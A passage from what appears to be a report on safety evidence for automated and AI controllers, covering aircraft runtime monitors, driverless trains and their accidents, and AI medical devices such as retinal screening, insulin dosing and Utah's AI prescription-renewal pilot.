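MCAS also illustrates the opposite error, in which an automatic function intervenes when it shouldn't. It was a fairly simple function that acted against the pilots when it detected a dangerous condition, and it did so because of false data from one sensor. A runtime monitor can also intervene wrongly. Suppose it takes over unnecessarily once in 10,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of those takeovers leads to a crash. False alarms alone would cause one crash every 10 million hours, 100 times the rate the FAA allows. If the monitor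 reads the same sensors as the controller, a single false reading can also cause errors in both.

Runtime assurance is still the most promising way to use an AI controller that nobody can fully verify. It works best where a few physical limits cover most of the hazards and the backup can reach a safe state. But much of the safety then comes from the monitor and the backup, and improving the controller's benchmark score adds little.

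### Undoing a mistake in software and in flight

AI agents correct some of their own mistakes on software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) classified the reasons for failure in samples of unsuccessful runs. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by an early version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by the later model o1. The samples were small, and o1 was failing at harder tasks. The paper also reported that agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback. Both models are now old, and newer ones are probably better at recovering, although Zhao's reanalysis found no good evidence that failure rates fall as a task goes on.

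Recovering from mistakes is unusually easy in software. When an agent breaks a program, a test can reveal the error within seconds. The agent can then restore the previous version and test another fix, and the program does not get worse while the agent decides what to do. Benchmarks normally score only the final result, so an agent that breaks and repairs the program ten times scores the same as one that never broke it.

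An aircraft keeps moving while its controller works out what went wrong. It does not automatically regain lost height, and each attempt at recovery starts from where the last one ended. On the MAX, incomplete corrections could make matters worse. Each use of the trim switches reset MCAS, so a pilot who moved the stabiliser only part of the way back faced another activation from a worse starting position. Repeated corrections therefore helped only if each one was nearly complete.

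Evidence that AI agents can correct their own mistakes in software would apply best to other work where mistakes can be caught and fixed before they do harm. Before departure, for example, an agent could draw up a flight plan, have a separate program check the fuel and route, and revise the plan until it passed. Replanning at cruising altitude with hours of fuel left is similar, provided that something else is flying the aircraft and checks the new plan before anyone acts on it.

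The evidence would not apply to a landing in gusty wind or an engine failure just after take-off, where the agent may have a few seconds, no second attempt, and no test that detects an error before the aircraft is in danger. The evidence may not apply to slower decisions either, if no check independent of the agent can detect a wrong decision.

Evaluators could measure part of this difference by running the same tasks with undo disabled, letting the situation deteriorate while the agent computes its next action, and counting every dangerous intermediate state as a failure even if the agent later repairs it. They could also record how long each correction takes, so engineers can compare it with the time available in the intended job.

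## Railways: driverless trains and the option of stopping

Unlike an aircraft, a train can usually stop and wait for help. This is partly why railways have run passenger trains with no staff on board for over 40 years. According to UITP, the international association of public transport, such trains run on more than 1,000 km of metro line every day. But stopping protects passengers only if something detects the need to stop and the train does not start moving again too soon.

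### Grades of automation

Railways classify automation by grades of automation (GoA), which come from IEC 62267, the international standard for automated urban railways. *Goal-setting Principles*, guidance on unattended trains from the British rail regulator (ORR), uses the same grades.

| Grade | Name | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | On-sight | The driver does everything, by eye |
| GoA1 | Non-automated | The driver drives, and a protection system can brake |
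| GoA2 | Semi-automated | Software drives between stations while the driver watches the line |
| GoA3 | Driverless | Software drives, and an attendant handles doors and emergencies |
| GoA4 | Unattended | Software does everything, with no staff on board |

GoA2 is supervised automation. From GoA3 upwards the driving is unsupervised, because the attendant may be nowhere near the front of the train.

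On a driverless metro, one system drives the train and others keep it safe. The interlocking blocks any route that conflicts with another train's. Automatic train protection (ATP) compares the train's speed and position with the limits for that stretch of line and brakes if the train exceeds them. Automatic train operation (ATO) does the driving, which includes accelerating, slowing down and stopping at the platform.

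If the ATO commands 90 km/h where the limit is 60, the ATP brakes the train, and the passengers are delayed but unharmed. Engineers therefore develop the interlocking and the ATP to SIL 4 and can develop the ATO less strictly. Runtime assurance in aircraft uses the same idea, but it is much easier to apply to trains because the limits are a speed and a stopping point on a fixed track, and the backup only has to brake.

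An AI system with any time horizon could replace automatic train operation (ATO) without much change to the safety case. A longer time horizon would make trains smoother and more punctual, but hardly safer. However, automatic train protection (ATP) protects only against dangers covered by its limits. A train may stay within those limits while dragging a passenger by a trapped coat or hitting a fallen tree.

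### How a railway wins approval

For each hazard, railway engineers set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency at which it may occur. In the European Train Control System (ETCS), Europe's standard form of ATP, the main hazard is a train going faster or further than the limits supplied to the system allow. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), gives the tolerable rate as two such events per billion hours for each train. The onboard and trackside equipment must each meet a limit of one per billion hours, which corresponds to SIL 4.

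As in aviation, that number covers only random failures. To guard against design mistakes, engineers rely on a family of European standards. EN 50126 covers managing safety throughout a system's life, EN 50129 covers the safety case for signalling, and EN 50716 covers software. Under EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, developers turned the client's needs into requirements, then a design, then code, and checked each stage against the one before. They then tested the finished program against each earlier stage. EN 50716 has an annex on AI, but *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports that the annex describes the challenges only in general terms.

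Anyone who makes a significant change to a railway in the EU must also follow the common safety method, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) lays down. A change is more likely to count as significant if it is novel or complex, if a failure could be severe, or if the company could not monitor or reverse it. The company lists every hazard it can reasonably foresee and justifies accepting each one in at least one of three ways:

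- **Codes of practice.** The company follows widely recognised rules that control the hazard.
- **Comparison with a reference system.** It shows that the new system is at least as safe as one already proven in use, with similar functions and interfaces and in similar conditions.
- **Explicit risk estimation.** It estimates how often the hazard will cause harm and how bad the harm will be, and compares the result with a legal criterion.

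*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) added numerical targets for the third option. If a technical failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has demonstrated a failure rate of at most one per billion operating hours. For accidents that typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is one per 10 million operating hours.

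A learned controller does not fit easily into any of these. No widely recognised code of practice covers it, and explicit estimation faces the same testing problem as in aviation. That leaves comparison, which needs an existing system that does the same job in the same conditions. For watching the line, the obvious candidate is the human driver.

An independent assessment body checks both the process and the result. The company usually appoints this assessor and can reject the assessor's conclusions if it documents why. Another assessor is required to accept an earlier approval only if the system will operate under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions.

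### A closed metro and an open freight line

The Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama, a small metro with rubber-tyred trains, has a narrow operating domain. Its trains shuttle along 10.8 km of their own concrete track, and every platform has gates that open and close with the train doors to keep people off the track. The operator opened the line in 1989 with drivers, switched to automatic driving with crew on board in 1992, and began unattended running in 1994.

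Rio Tinto's AutoHaul system runs iron ore trains on open track in the remote Pilbara region of Western Australia. Engineering News' *Rio Tinto autonomous train makes first delivery 280 km away* describes the first delivery in 2018, when three locomotives took about 28,000 tonnes of ore to the port of Cape Lambert. Operators monitored the journey from Perth, more than 1,500 km away. But a train that heavy typically needs more than a kilometre to stop, so a remote operator could rarely prevent a collision with something on the line.

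E&MJ's *Rio Tinto completes rollout of AutoHaul rail program* lists the safety equipment on the locomotives: automatic train protection, a collision detection system and a camera that records the view ahead. Much of the remaining safety comes from the operating domain, because the trains carry ore instead of passengers, few people live near the line, and one company controls the mines, the railway and the port.

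Rio Tinto also built up its evidence in stages. In 2017, staff from the national rail safety regulator attended a 100 km trial run without a driver. Mining Technology's *Rio Tinto completes trial run of autonomous rail programme* describes it as the first fully autonomous heavy-haul journey in Australia. The regulator accredited the system in May 2018, and the company then introduced the trains gradually (Rio Tinto, 2018). In Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*, a member of the project team says winning over the regulator was one of the biggest challenges, because there were "so many hazards to mitigate".

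The operating record could not have replaced that work. Rio Tinto expected to ship 330 to 340 million tonnes from the Pilbara in 2018, or about 12,000 trainloads of 28,000 tonnes. If each round trip involves ten hours of running, the trains run for about 120,000 hours a year. At that rate, the network would have to operate for 25,000 years without a dangerous failure to demonstrate a rate below one per billion hours. The record also includes an accident in May 2024, when a driverless train ran into stationary wagons near Karratha, though nobody was hurt.

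### Yokohama: the train that left backwards

On the evening of 1 June 2019, a train on the Kanazawa Seaside Line set off from the Shin-Sugita terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffer stop at the end of the track. Seventeen of the 25 passengers were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traces the accident to one broken wire.

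Two wires controlled which way the motors turned, one carrying current on outbound trips and the other on inbound trips. If neither carried current, the motor controller kept the last direction it had received. The outbound wire had been rubbing against a steel edge, and it broke during an outbound trip about an hour before the accident.

| Journey | State of the wires | Direction of the motors |
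|---|---|---|
| Outbound, after the break | Both dead | Outbound, from memory (correct) |
| Inbound | Inbound wire live | Inbound (correct) |
| Outbound again, at 20:15 | Both dead | Inbound, from memory (wrong) |

The train therefore completed one journey and made another with the fault present, and no alarm sounded. Three safeguards could have caught the fault at the terminus:

- **The direction check.** The train's computer confirmed to the station that the direction was set to outbound. But it read a different wire, the one that selects the leading cab, and that wire was working.
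- **The reverse-running detector.** It needed a signal from one of the two direction wires to establish which way was backwards. With both dead, it could not work.
- **The ATP.** It read the speed limit through an antenna in the car that should have been leading. That car was still in a section with a limit of 40 km/h, and the train reached only 25. The stricter section near the buffers began 86 millimetres too far back for the antenna to reach it before the crash.

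The buffer stop could absorb an impact at up to 10 km/h. The whole event took about eight seconds.

The broken wire that caused the failure also disabled the detector meant to catch it. The safety board notes that railways expect the crew of a staffed train to notice such a fault and stop, whereas an unattended system has to detect it by itself. Six other Japanese operators of unattended trains already had a simple safeguard that compares several direction signals, including the one that reaches the motors, and keeps the train from moving if they do not match.

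The designers missed the fault despite 32 design reviews between the operator and the manufacturer and another 31 meetings that included the makers of individual devices. Each company had a different idea of who was responsible for making the parts work together. The motor controller had a good record in ordinary trains, and the direction circuit was based on the line's older trains, so each part looked proven. The danger came from combining them. It had not appeared in 25 years of unattended running on the line because the older trains' motor controllers had no such memory.

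Railway engineers traditionally design equipment so that a dead wire causes a stop. In this train, the equipment carried on as before when two wires were dead. The train was already safe at the platform, but nothing kept it there when the direction signal was missing.

### The Cambrian line: an unnoticed loss of speed limits

The trains on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales had drivers, so the incident there tested the protection system instead of the driving software. The line uses ETCS and has no trackside signals. A control centre sends each train its speed limits by radio, and onboard equipment enforces them.

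Late on 19 October 2017, the computer that sends these limits detected conflicting permissions for two trains and restarted itself. Its designers had intended the restart as a safe response, and it happened 10 to 12 times a year. Trains got no new permission to move until staff allowed normal running to resume.

The restart erased the temporary speed limits because the computer held them in memory that did not survive a reset. A second computer should have sent them again, but the part of its program that did this had failed, probably because of a corrupted database. The same part also updated the signallers' display, so the display still showed the old information, with a green flag for each limit. Signallers were supposed to check the display against a printed list before they let trains run, and the two matched.

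The next morning three trains passed over the line, and their drivers reported nothing wrong. The fourth went through a 30 km/h limit near a level crossing at about 80 km/h. The limit was there to give people time to see a train coming before they crossed. Nobody was hurt, and the driver then reported a fault, 11 hours after the restart.

The second computer met only SIL 2, and its designers relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. The combined rate of dangerous failures would fall within the SIL 4 band if the signallers caught 99% of the computer's dangerous failures, which is HSE's figure for exceptionally good conditions. But one software failure both removed the limits and hid their absence, so the signallers could not have caught it. RAIB found that the programmers had no written requirement to send the display its data by a separate path.

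Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent assessor, came close to finding the problem. It objected that it had seen no full independent assessment of the second computer's software, but withdrew the objection after receiving a review by the French railway SNCF, which was installing a similar system. The French project later moved its temporary limits into permanent memory, which happened to remove the weakness, but the Welsh line never received that change.

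The case shows that dividing the work between ATO and ATP leaves a gap, because a SIL 4 system on a train will enforce whatever limits it receives, even if some are missing. Drivers on the Cambrian line also had to learn the temporary limits from a weekly notice, which gave them a source independent of the screen. Without an equivalent, such as a comparison with a separately stored list, a driverless train would drive at the higher speed.

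### When stopping is dangerous

In both incidents the trains were safe while stopped and became dangerous when they restarted. A safety case therefore needs evidence that a system can tell when it is safe to restart, using information that the original fault could not have corrupted. Remote restarts carry the same risk. After an earthquake in 2021, an automatic train on another Japanese line derailed. About ten minutes later a dispatcher restored power to move it to the next station, and equipment under the train sparked and smoked.

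Stopping a train is sometimes dangerous. In a tunnel fire, it is often safer to continue to a station or the open air, where passengers can get out and smoke can disperse. In November 1996, a train carrying lorries caught fire in the Channel Tunnel. The plan for such a fire was to drive out of the tunnel, but the driver stopped because a warning light indicated that the train might derail. Smoke surrounded the coach where people were travelling, though all 34 on board survived.

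The designers of an unattended train would have to decide in advance which of those two dangers should take priority, or rely on software to judge it at the time. Continuing also requires power, a clear line and working protection, so a system that responds to every fault by cutting power would be unsuitable for a long tunnel. For those few minutes a train, like an aircraft, needs backup equipment that keeps it running.

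Getting passengers out is also harder without staff on board. In Yokohama, employees reached the train within three minutes because it had crashed at a station. A train stuck between stations could wait much longer, and frightened passengers might climb down onto the track, so even an unnecessary stop carries some risk.

### Replacing the driver's eyes

Metros keep people and objects off the track with tunnels, fences and platform gates. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) argues that fencing all main lines would cost too much, so a driverless train there must detect obstacles itself. Conventional programming cannot reliably recognise a person or a fallen tree in a camera image, so machine learning becomes part of the safety function.

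Detecting obstacles in time is harder for trains than for cars because trains need more distance to stop. A regional train braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 790 m to stop from 120 km/h, but only about 90 m from 40 km/h. At the higher speed, the system must detect a person about 800 m away and determine whether they are on the train's track or the one beside it.

Detecting an object is also only part of the driver's job. *Beyond object identification* (2024) reports interviews with 33 train drivers about how they judge collision risk. As a train enters a station, for example, the driver has to judge whether someone near the track is likely to end up on it. An automated system would have to make the same judgement, because it would never keep to a timetable if it braked for everyone on a platform, and it would miss the few who were about to step off if it ignored them all.

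*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes a simulation with the same trade-off. Its image-recognition model often detected stop signals that did not exist. Without extra checks, the simulated train was safe in every run, but only because it stopped before the first nonexistent signal and stayed there. With a shield that used the known positions of real signals, 63 to 83% of runs were safe, depending on the other checks. The model was an early one, far from a product, but the result shows why a train's safety should be measured together with whether it makes progress.

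### How safe.trAIn argues for a learned component

The German government funded safe.trAIn, a research project that tried to build a safety case for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. Its method starts from a list of 22 known weaknesses of machine learning, such as wrong labels in the training data or poor performance in fog. For each, the developers:

1. work out what the weakness would mean for this train and its operating domain;
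2. set a requirement they can check, with a threshold where possible;
3. choose a test or a development practice that provides the evidence;
4. show that the result meets the requirement.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) demonstrates the method on one component, a network that marks which parts of a camera image are track.

Zeller and Schnitzer, who work at Siemens, report that the project found suitable methods for many of the weaknesses but did not demonstrate that it had dealt with four: differences between synthetic and real training images, unreliable behaviour in rare situations, uncertainty in the network's output, and changes in operating data over time. The second is especially serious because most of the remaining risk in a well-tested system is likely to come from rare situations.

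Another weakness is that experts often have to choose the thresholds by judgement, because nobody can clearly work out how a given amount of robustness affects the safety of the whole train. A network could therefore pass every check without anyone knowing its hazard rate. The method is still better than a single accuracy score because it makes developers examine each known cause of failure, but it can't guarantee that every cause is known. safe.trAIn also tested its system only in a virtual environment, according to the German standards body DIN. Its more lasting results may include two new specifications, for terminology and for describing operating domains, which the engineering association VDE initiated.

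*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) estimates a failure rate for obstacle detection on driverless freight trains. The estimate assumes that the system's several detection channels fail independently, so it would be too low if a common cause, such as fog, made more than one fail at once.

### The human driver as the standard

*Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) proposes using the driver as the reference system under the common safety method. This could make approval much easier. Drivers often can't see far enough ahead to stop in time, so a camera system might match them even if its failure rate were nowhere near as low as one in a billion hours. Waymo made a similar comparison with human motorists.

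Regulators would first need to know how well human drivers perform, but few researchers had published measurements. Tagiew and Balaji therefore released 711 measurements from controlled experiments, which varied the train's speed, its protection system, and the obstacle's size and colour contrast. They recorded the driver's reaction time and the distance to the obstacle.

These data help set a typical detection distance but provide little evidence about rare misses. Even if the drivers had noticed every obstacle, 711 trials could show only that they miss fewer than about one in 240. People in an experiment may also be more alert than a driver six hours into a night shift, which would make the standard too strict.

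The comparison also has to cover the right functions. Tagiew and Balaji point out that a vision system replaces only some of what a driver does. A driver may also feel a bump in the track, smell smoke or warn other trains by radio. An operator that removed the driver would have to show that something else covers each of these tasks, or that losing the task does not matter.

### Trials without passengers

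The leading German trial avoids many of these difficulties by limiting where and how its trains run. In the AutomatedTrain project, Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners automated the trips that trains make between sidings and the first or last station. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Germany's rail digitalisation programme, says the trains carry no passengers and go no faster than 40 km/h. The project equipped two prototype trains and planned to present its results at the InnoTrans trade fair in 2026.

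Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reports that a Mireo train has now made a fully automated trip on an open network. After receiving a command to start, the train prepared itself, ran its self-tests and drove off without a driver. European specifications for GoA3 and GoA4 on main lines are still in development, and engineers planned a 2026 demonstration on a Czech regional line to contribute to them.

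Starting with empty trains is sensible, and the trips also free drivers for passenger services. At 40 km/h the train can stop within about 90 m, and with nobody on board an unnecessary stop only causes a delay. On a full train at 120 km/h, the same detection system would have to spot obstacles nearly nine times as far away, and its false alarms could leave hundreds of people stranded in a tunnel.

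## Medical devices: autonomous diagnosis, insulin dosing and prescription renewal

Medical regulators weigh a device's expected benefit against its risks for a stated use. They can therefore approve a device that makes frequent errors if patients would do worse without it. The main evidence is often a clinical trial rather than a failure rate per hour. Unlike a time horizon, a trial measures performance on real patients, but most trials are too small to reveal rare harm.

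### Standards and routes to market

Most manufacturers manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971. They list the ways a device could lead to harm and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. They then reduce the risks, first by changing the design, then by adding protection such as alarms, and only then by warnings and training. Each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as the standard has no numerical limit like aviation's one in a billion. The manufacturer must show that the medical benefit outweighs any remaining risk that exceeds its criteria.

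IEC 62304 sorts medical device software into three classes: A if a failure cannot injure anyone, B if it could cause a minor injury, and C if it could kill or seriously injure someone. When manufacturers choose the class, they must assume that the software will fail, because there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of failure. As in aviation, the class determines how rigorous the development must be but does not imply a failure rate.

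The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three main routes to market for medical devices. Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. A 510(k) clearance requires evidence that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. It usually creates special controls, which are requirements that later devices of the same kind must also meet.

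### IDx-DR: a diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and treatment works best if it starts early. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, lets an ordinary clinic test for the disease. Staff photograph both eyes, and without a clinician reading the images, the software reports whether it has detected more than mild disease or that the images are too poor to judge. In April 2018 IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

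The evidence came from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed eyes before took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and three experienced readers graded them by majority vote. The system's maker, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and withheld the results from IDx until the data were final.

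The trial measured the system's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. The researchers discussed the thresholds with the FDA in advance.

| | Level to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8 to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3 to 92.7% |

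Both results exceeded their targets, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% target. The trial is therefore strong evidence that sensitivity is above about 82%, and weaker evidence that it is at least 85%.

The main analysis left out 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial. Forty of them had no complete expert grading. If the system had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which is still high enough to rule out a true sensitivity of 75%. The other 33 had images that the system rejected, and ten of these people had the disease. Counting those ten as misses as well would be too harsh, because the system reported that it could not produce a result, and a clinic can send such patients to a specialist.

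### What happens after a wrong result

The system missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 without it. A patient who is wrongly flagged sees an eye specialist, who examines them before any treatment. A miss is more serious because the patient goes home reassured. About one in 23 people the system cleared had more than mild disease. The share would probably be lower in ordinary use, since the researchers recruited extra people at high risk.

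A safety function that failed 13% of the time would not qualify even for SIL 1, but three things make that rate acceptable here. The disease usually develops slowly, so a yearly test gives most patients another chance. The worst cases are the easiest to detect, and the system found all 16 people with the most advanced form, though it missed 4 of the 51 whose disease threatened their sight by the strictest measure. The alternative, direct examination by an ophthalmologist, found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases in three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite.

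Suppose 1,000 people have the disease. If half of them saw an ophthalmologist as good as those in the best of the three studies, the doctors would find 365 cases. If all 1,000 took the AI test at their usual clinic, it would find about 870.

A second screening is less of a safeguard than it seems, however, because the same software may well miss the disease again until it gets worse.

The system is also designed to detect only one disease. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the system did not flag six of them. A specialist doing the same examination might have noticed the enlargement. As with train drivers, removing the person also removes tasks that the comparison did not cover.

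The system missed 13% of cases in clinics, whereas an almost identical version had missed 3% on a laboratory dataset (97% sensitivity). The trial's stricter reference standard explains part of the difference, and less expert photography and a less selected group of patients probably explain the rest. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much performance can drop between a test set and real use for a system doing the same narrow task in both.

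### Evidence since 2018

By the maker's count, more than 1,000 clinics have deployed the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. That figure says little about accuracy, since a patient with a negative result normally has no specialist examination that would reveal a mistake. Stronger evidence comes from studies that compare AI results with expert readings or measure what patients do next. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites two:

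- In England's national screening programme, a competing system called EyeArt detected 95.7% of cases that needed referral, over 30,405 consecutive screenings.
- In a randomised trial called ACCESS, autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%.

*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three further trials of another competitor, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total. Eight years after the first approval, multiple prospective trials support autonomous screening for this disease, though none would support using the same software for a different disease.

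### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery systems run day and night. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, a program calculates the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. People with type 1 diabetes need this insulin because their bodies make little or none of the hormone, which lowers blood glucose. Too much can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

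Wearers of most automated insulin dosing systems still have to enter their meals. Between meals and overnight, nobody checks the individual doses, so control is unsupervised except when an error sets off an alarm. The software is usually conventional rather than a neural network, but these systems show how regulators handle continuous control of a patient.

Control-IQ, from the American company Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. If it predicts less than 70 mg/dL, it stops the steady background supply of insulin. If it predicts more than 180, it can give an extra dose, but only 60% of the calculated amount, at most once an hour and never more than 6 units. If sensor readings stop for about 20 minutes, the pump goes back to a preset rate that the wearer has programmed with a doctor.

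The dose limits hold even if the prediction is badly wrong, which makes them a simple form of runtime assurance. However, 6 units could still seriously harm a small child.

Neither fallback, stopping the pump or running it at a preset rate, is safe for long. Stopping the pump prevents a further overdose, but insulin already under the skin keeps working for several hours. Pumps hold only fast-acting insulin, so a wearer whose pump stays off can develop ketoacidosis within hours. The preset rate avoids both problems but cannot adjust for exercise, illness or a forgotten meal. Safety then depends on an alarm waking the wearer and on the wearer knowing what to do.

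### What the insulin trials measured

In 2019 Sue Brown of the University of Virginia and colleagues published a six-month trial of Control-IQ in 168 people with type 1 diabetes. They randomly assigned 112 to the automated system and 56 to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. The main measure, the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system and stayed at 59% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 14), or about 2.6 hours a day.

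Nobody in either group had severe low blood glucose, but one person using the automated system had ketoacidosis. The 112 users spent a combined total of about 56 years on the system. By the failure-free bound, severe low glucose therefore occurs less than once in about 160,000 hours of use, which would fall in the SIL 1 band.

The trial was large enough to show a benefit that users would notice every day, but far too small to measure the rate of fatal failures. The FDA could still reasonably conclude that the benefit outweighed the risk, because people with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin anyway, and those who set their own doses also make dangerous mistakes. Airline passengers, by contrast, already have a safer alternative to an unproven autopilot in the existing cockpit.

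### Special controls and recalls

The FDA authorised Control-IQ in December 2019 through the De Novo route, creating a category for dosing programs that work with pumps and sensors from different makers. The category's special controls require clinical evidence, user testing and secure communication between the components. The maker must also show that treatment stays safe when the connection fails and when it returns, the kind of transition that caused problems in Yokohama and on the Cambrian line.

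Sensors have their own accuracy limits. For readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL, for example, the maker must show with 95% confidence that more than 99% are within 40% of the laboratory value. A sensor that barely met this limit could give almost three readings a day that were off by more than 40%. The controller can tolerate a single bad reading because another follows five minutes later and the dose limits restrict how much insulin it can give in between. Several bad readings in a row are much more dangerous. This happens, for instance, when a sleeping person lies on the sensor and it reads too low for an hour.

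Recalls show where failures have arisen in practice:

- **A phone app drained the pump.** In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting. Each restart used the Bluetooth connection, which ran down the pump's battery until it shut off. The company had 224 reports of injuries.
- **An app lost a decimal point.** In 2023 Insulet warned users of its Omnipod 5 Android app that it could drop a decimal point typed as the first character, so that .5 units became 5.
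- **Sensors read too low.** In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave falsely low readings. It had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected.

The dosing program did not miscalculate from correct data in any of these cases, so even a long test of the program alone would have missed all three faults. The Abbott fault resembles the one on the 737 MAX. In an automated system, a falsely low reading makes the controller cut the insulin, and the alarm then prompts the wearer to eat sugar. The alarm is meant as a safeguard, but it makes the error worse because it relies on the same sensor as the controller.

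### Utah: prescription renewals by AI

Utah's pilot is more relevant to general-purpose agents because the system is a chatbot built on language models. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic use it to renew prescriptions, under a programme that temporarily waives certain laws. The company's co-founders describe renewals as routine work that delays treatment and burdens doctors.

The patient proves their identity and photographs the label on the medicine. The system checks a national database of dispensed drugs, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment or change a dose.

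The terms, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), reduce human review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

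Accounts of these thresholds differ. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the first threshold as 250 renewals for each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase.

In the second phase, the system is unsupervised with respect to any harm that occurs before a doctor reviews the renewal. For many drugs this matters little, since an unnecessary extra week of a cholesterol tablet rarely hurts anyone. In the third phase, review measures quality but provides little protection, because 90 to 95% of renewals never reach a doctor unless the system refers them or a patient or pharmacist requests a review. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and made one dangerous error per 1,000, a 10% sample would include such an error about once every ten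 months.

Patients could also be harmed before the data showed a problem. Even if all 250 patients in the first phase avoided serious harm, this would show only that the risk was below about 1.2% per patient. If the 1,000 patients in the second phase also avoided it, that upper limit would fall to 0.24%.

### The 99% agreement rate

Doctronic's main evidence was its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care video consultations. The system's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The figures impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that a department spokesperson said the system's prescription recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases.

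But the study did not test renewals. It covered urgent care, which mostly concerns new complaints. The pilot concerns long-term treatment, where the main danger is that something has changed since the last prescription. The test also seems to have been undemanding. The system and the doctor disagreed about the diagnosis in nearly a fifth of cases but almost never about treatment, so many different diagnoses must have led to much the same plan.

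The pilot itself has now produced more relevant figures. Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed 28% to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the doctors' verdicts, which work out as follows:

| System's decision | Reviewing doctor's view | Cases per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
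| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a doctor | Thought it too cautious | 9 |

Agreement was therefore about 85% overall, and 91% when the system recommended renewal. The 91% figure matters more for safety, because in later phases the renewals the system recommends would go out without a doctor.

A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one of the two approved. This count is generous, because a second doctor might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first had approved, but nobody reviewed those again.

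The doctors judged each case from the information the system had gathered, so they could not notice what was missing. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney problem, the system and the doctor will probably agree, and both will be wrong. Agreement between them cannot measure errors caused by missing information, which may be the most important kind for long-term medicines.

### Which drugs, and what the system cannot see

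The list of about 190 drugs leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The list limits the AI's operating domain, just as running empty at 40 km/h limits a train's, and this limit probably improves safety more than any feature of the AI.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) explains that the dispensing database lacks the kidney tests relevant to metformin and the thyroid tests that a full health record would show. Yet metformin and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine are both on the approved list. The memorandum also acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term treatment.

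The office nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records. It argued that many existing services also renew prescriptions without these records. Utah pharmacists, for example, may give an emergency refill based on their own files. By one estimate, failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year, so refusing a renewal carries a risk too. These are fair points, but a pharmacist can see the patient and may be able to take their blood pressure. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) made this objection about lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that the system can renew.

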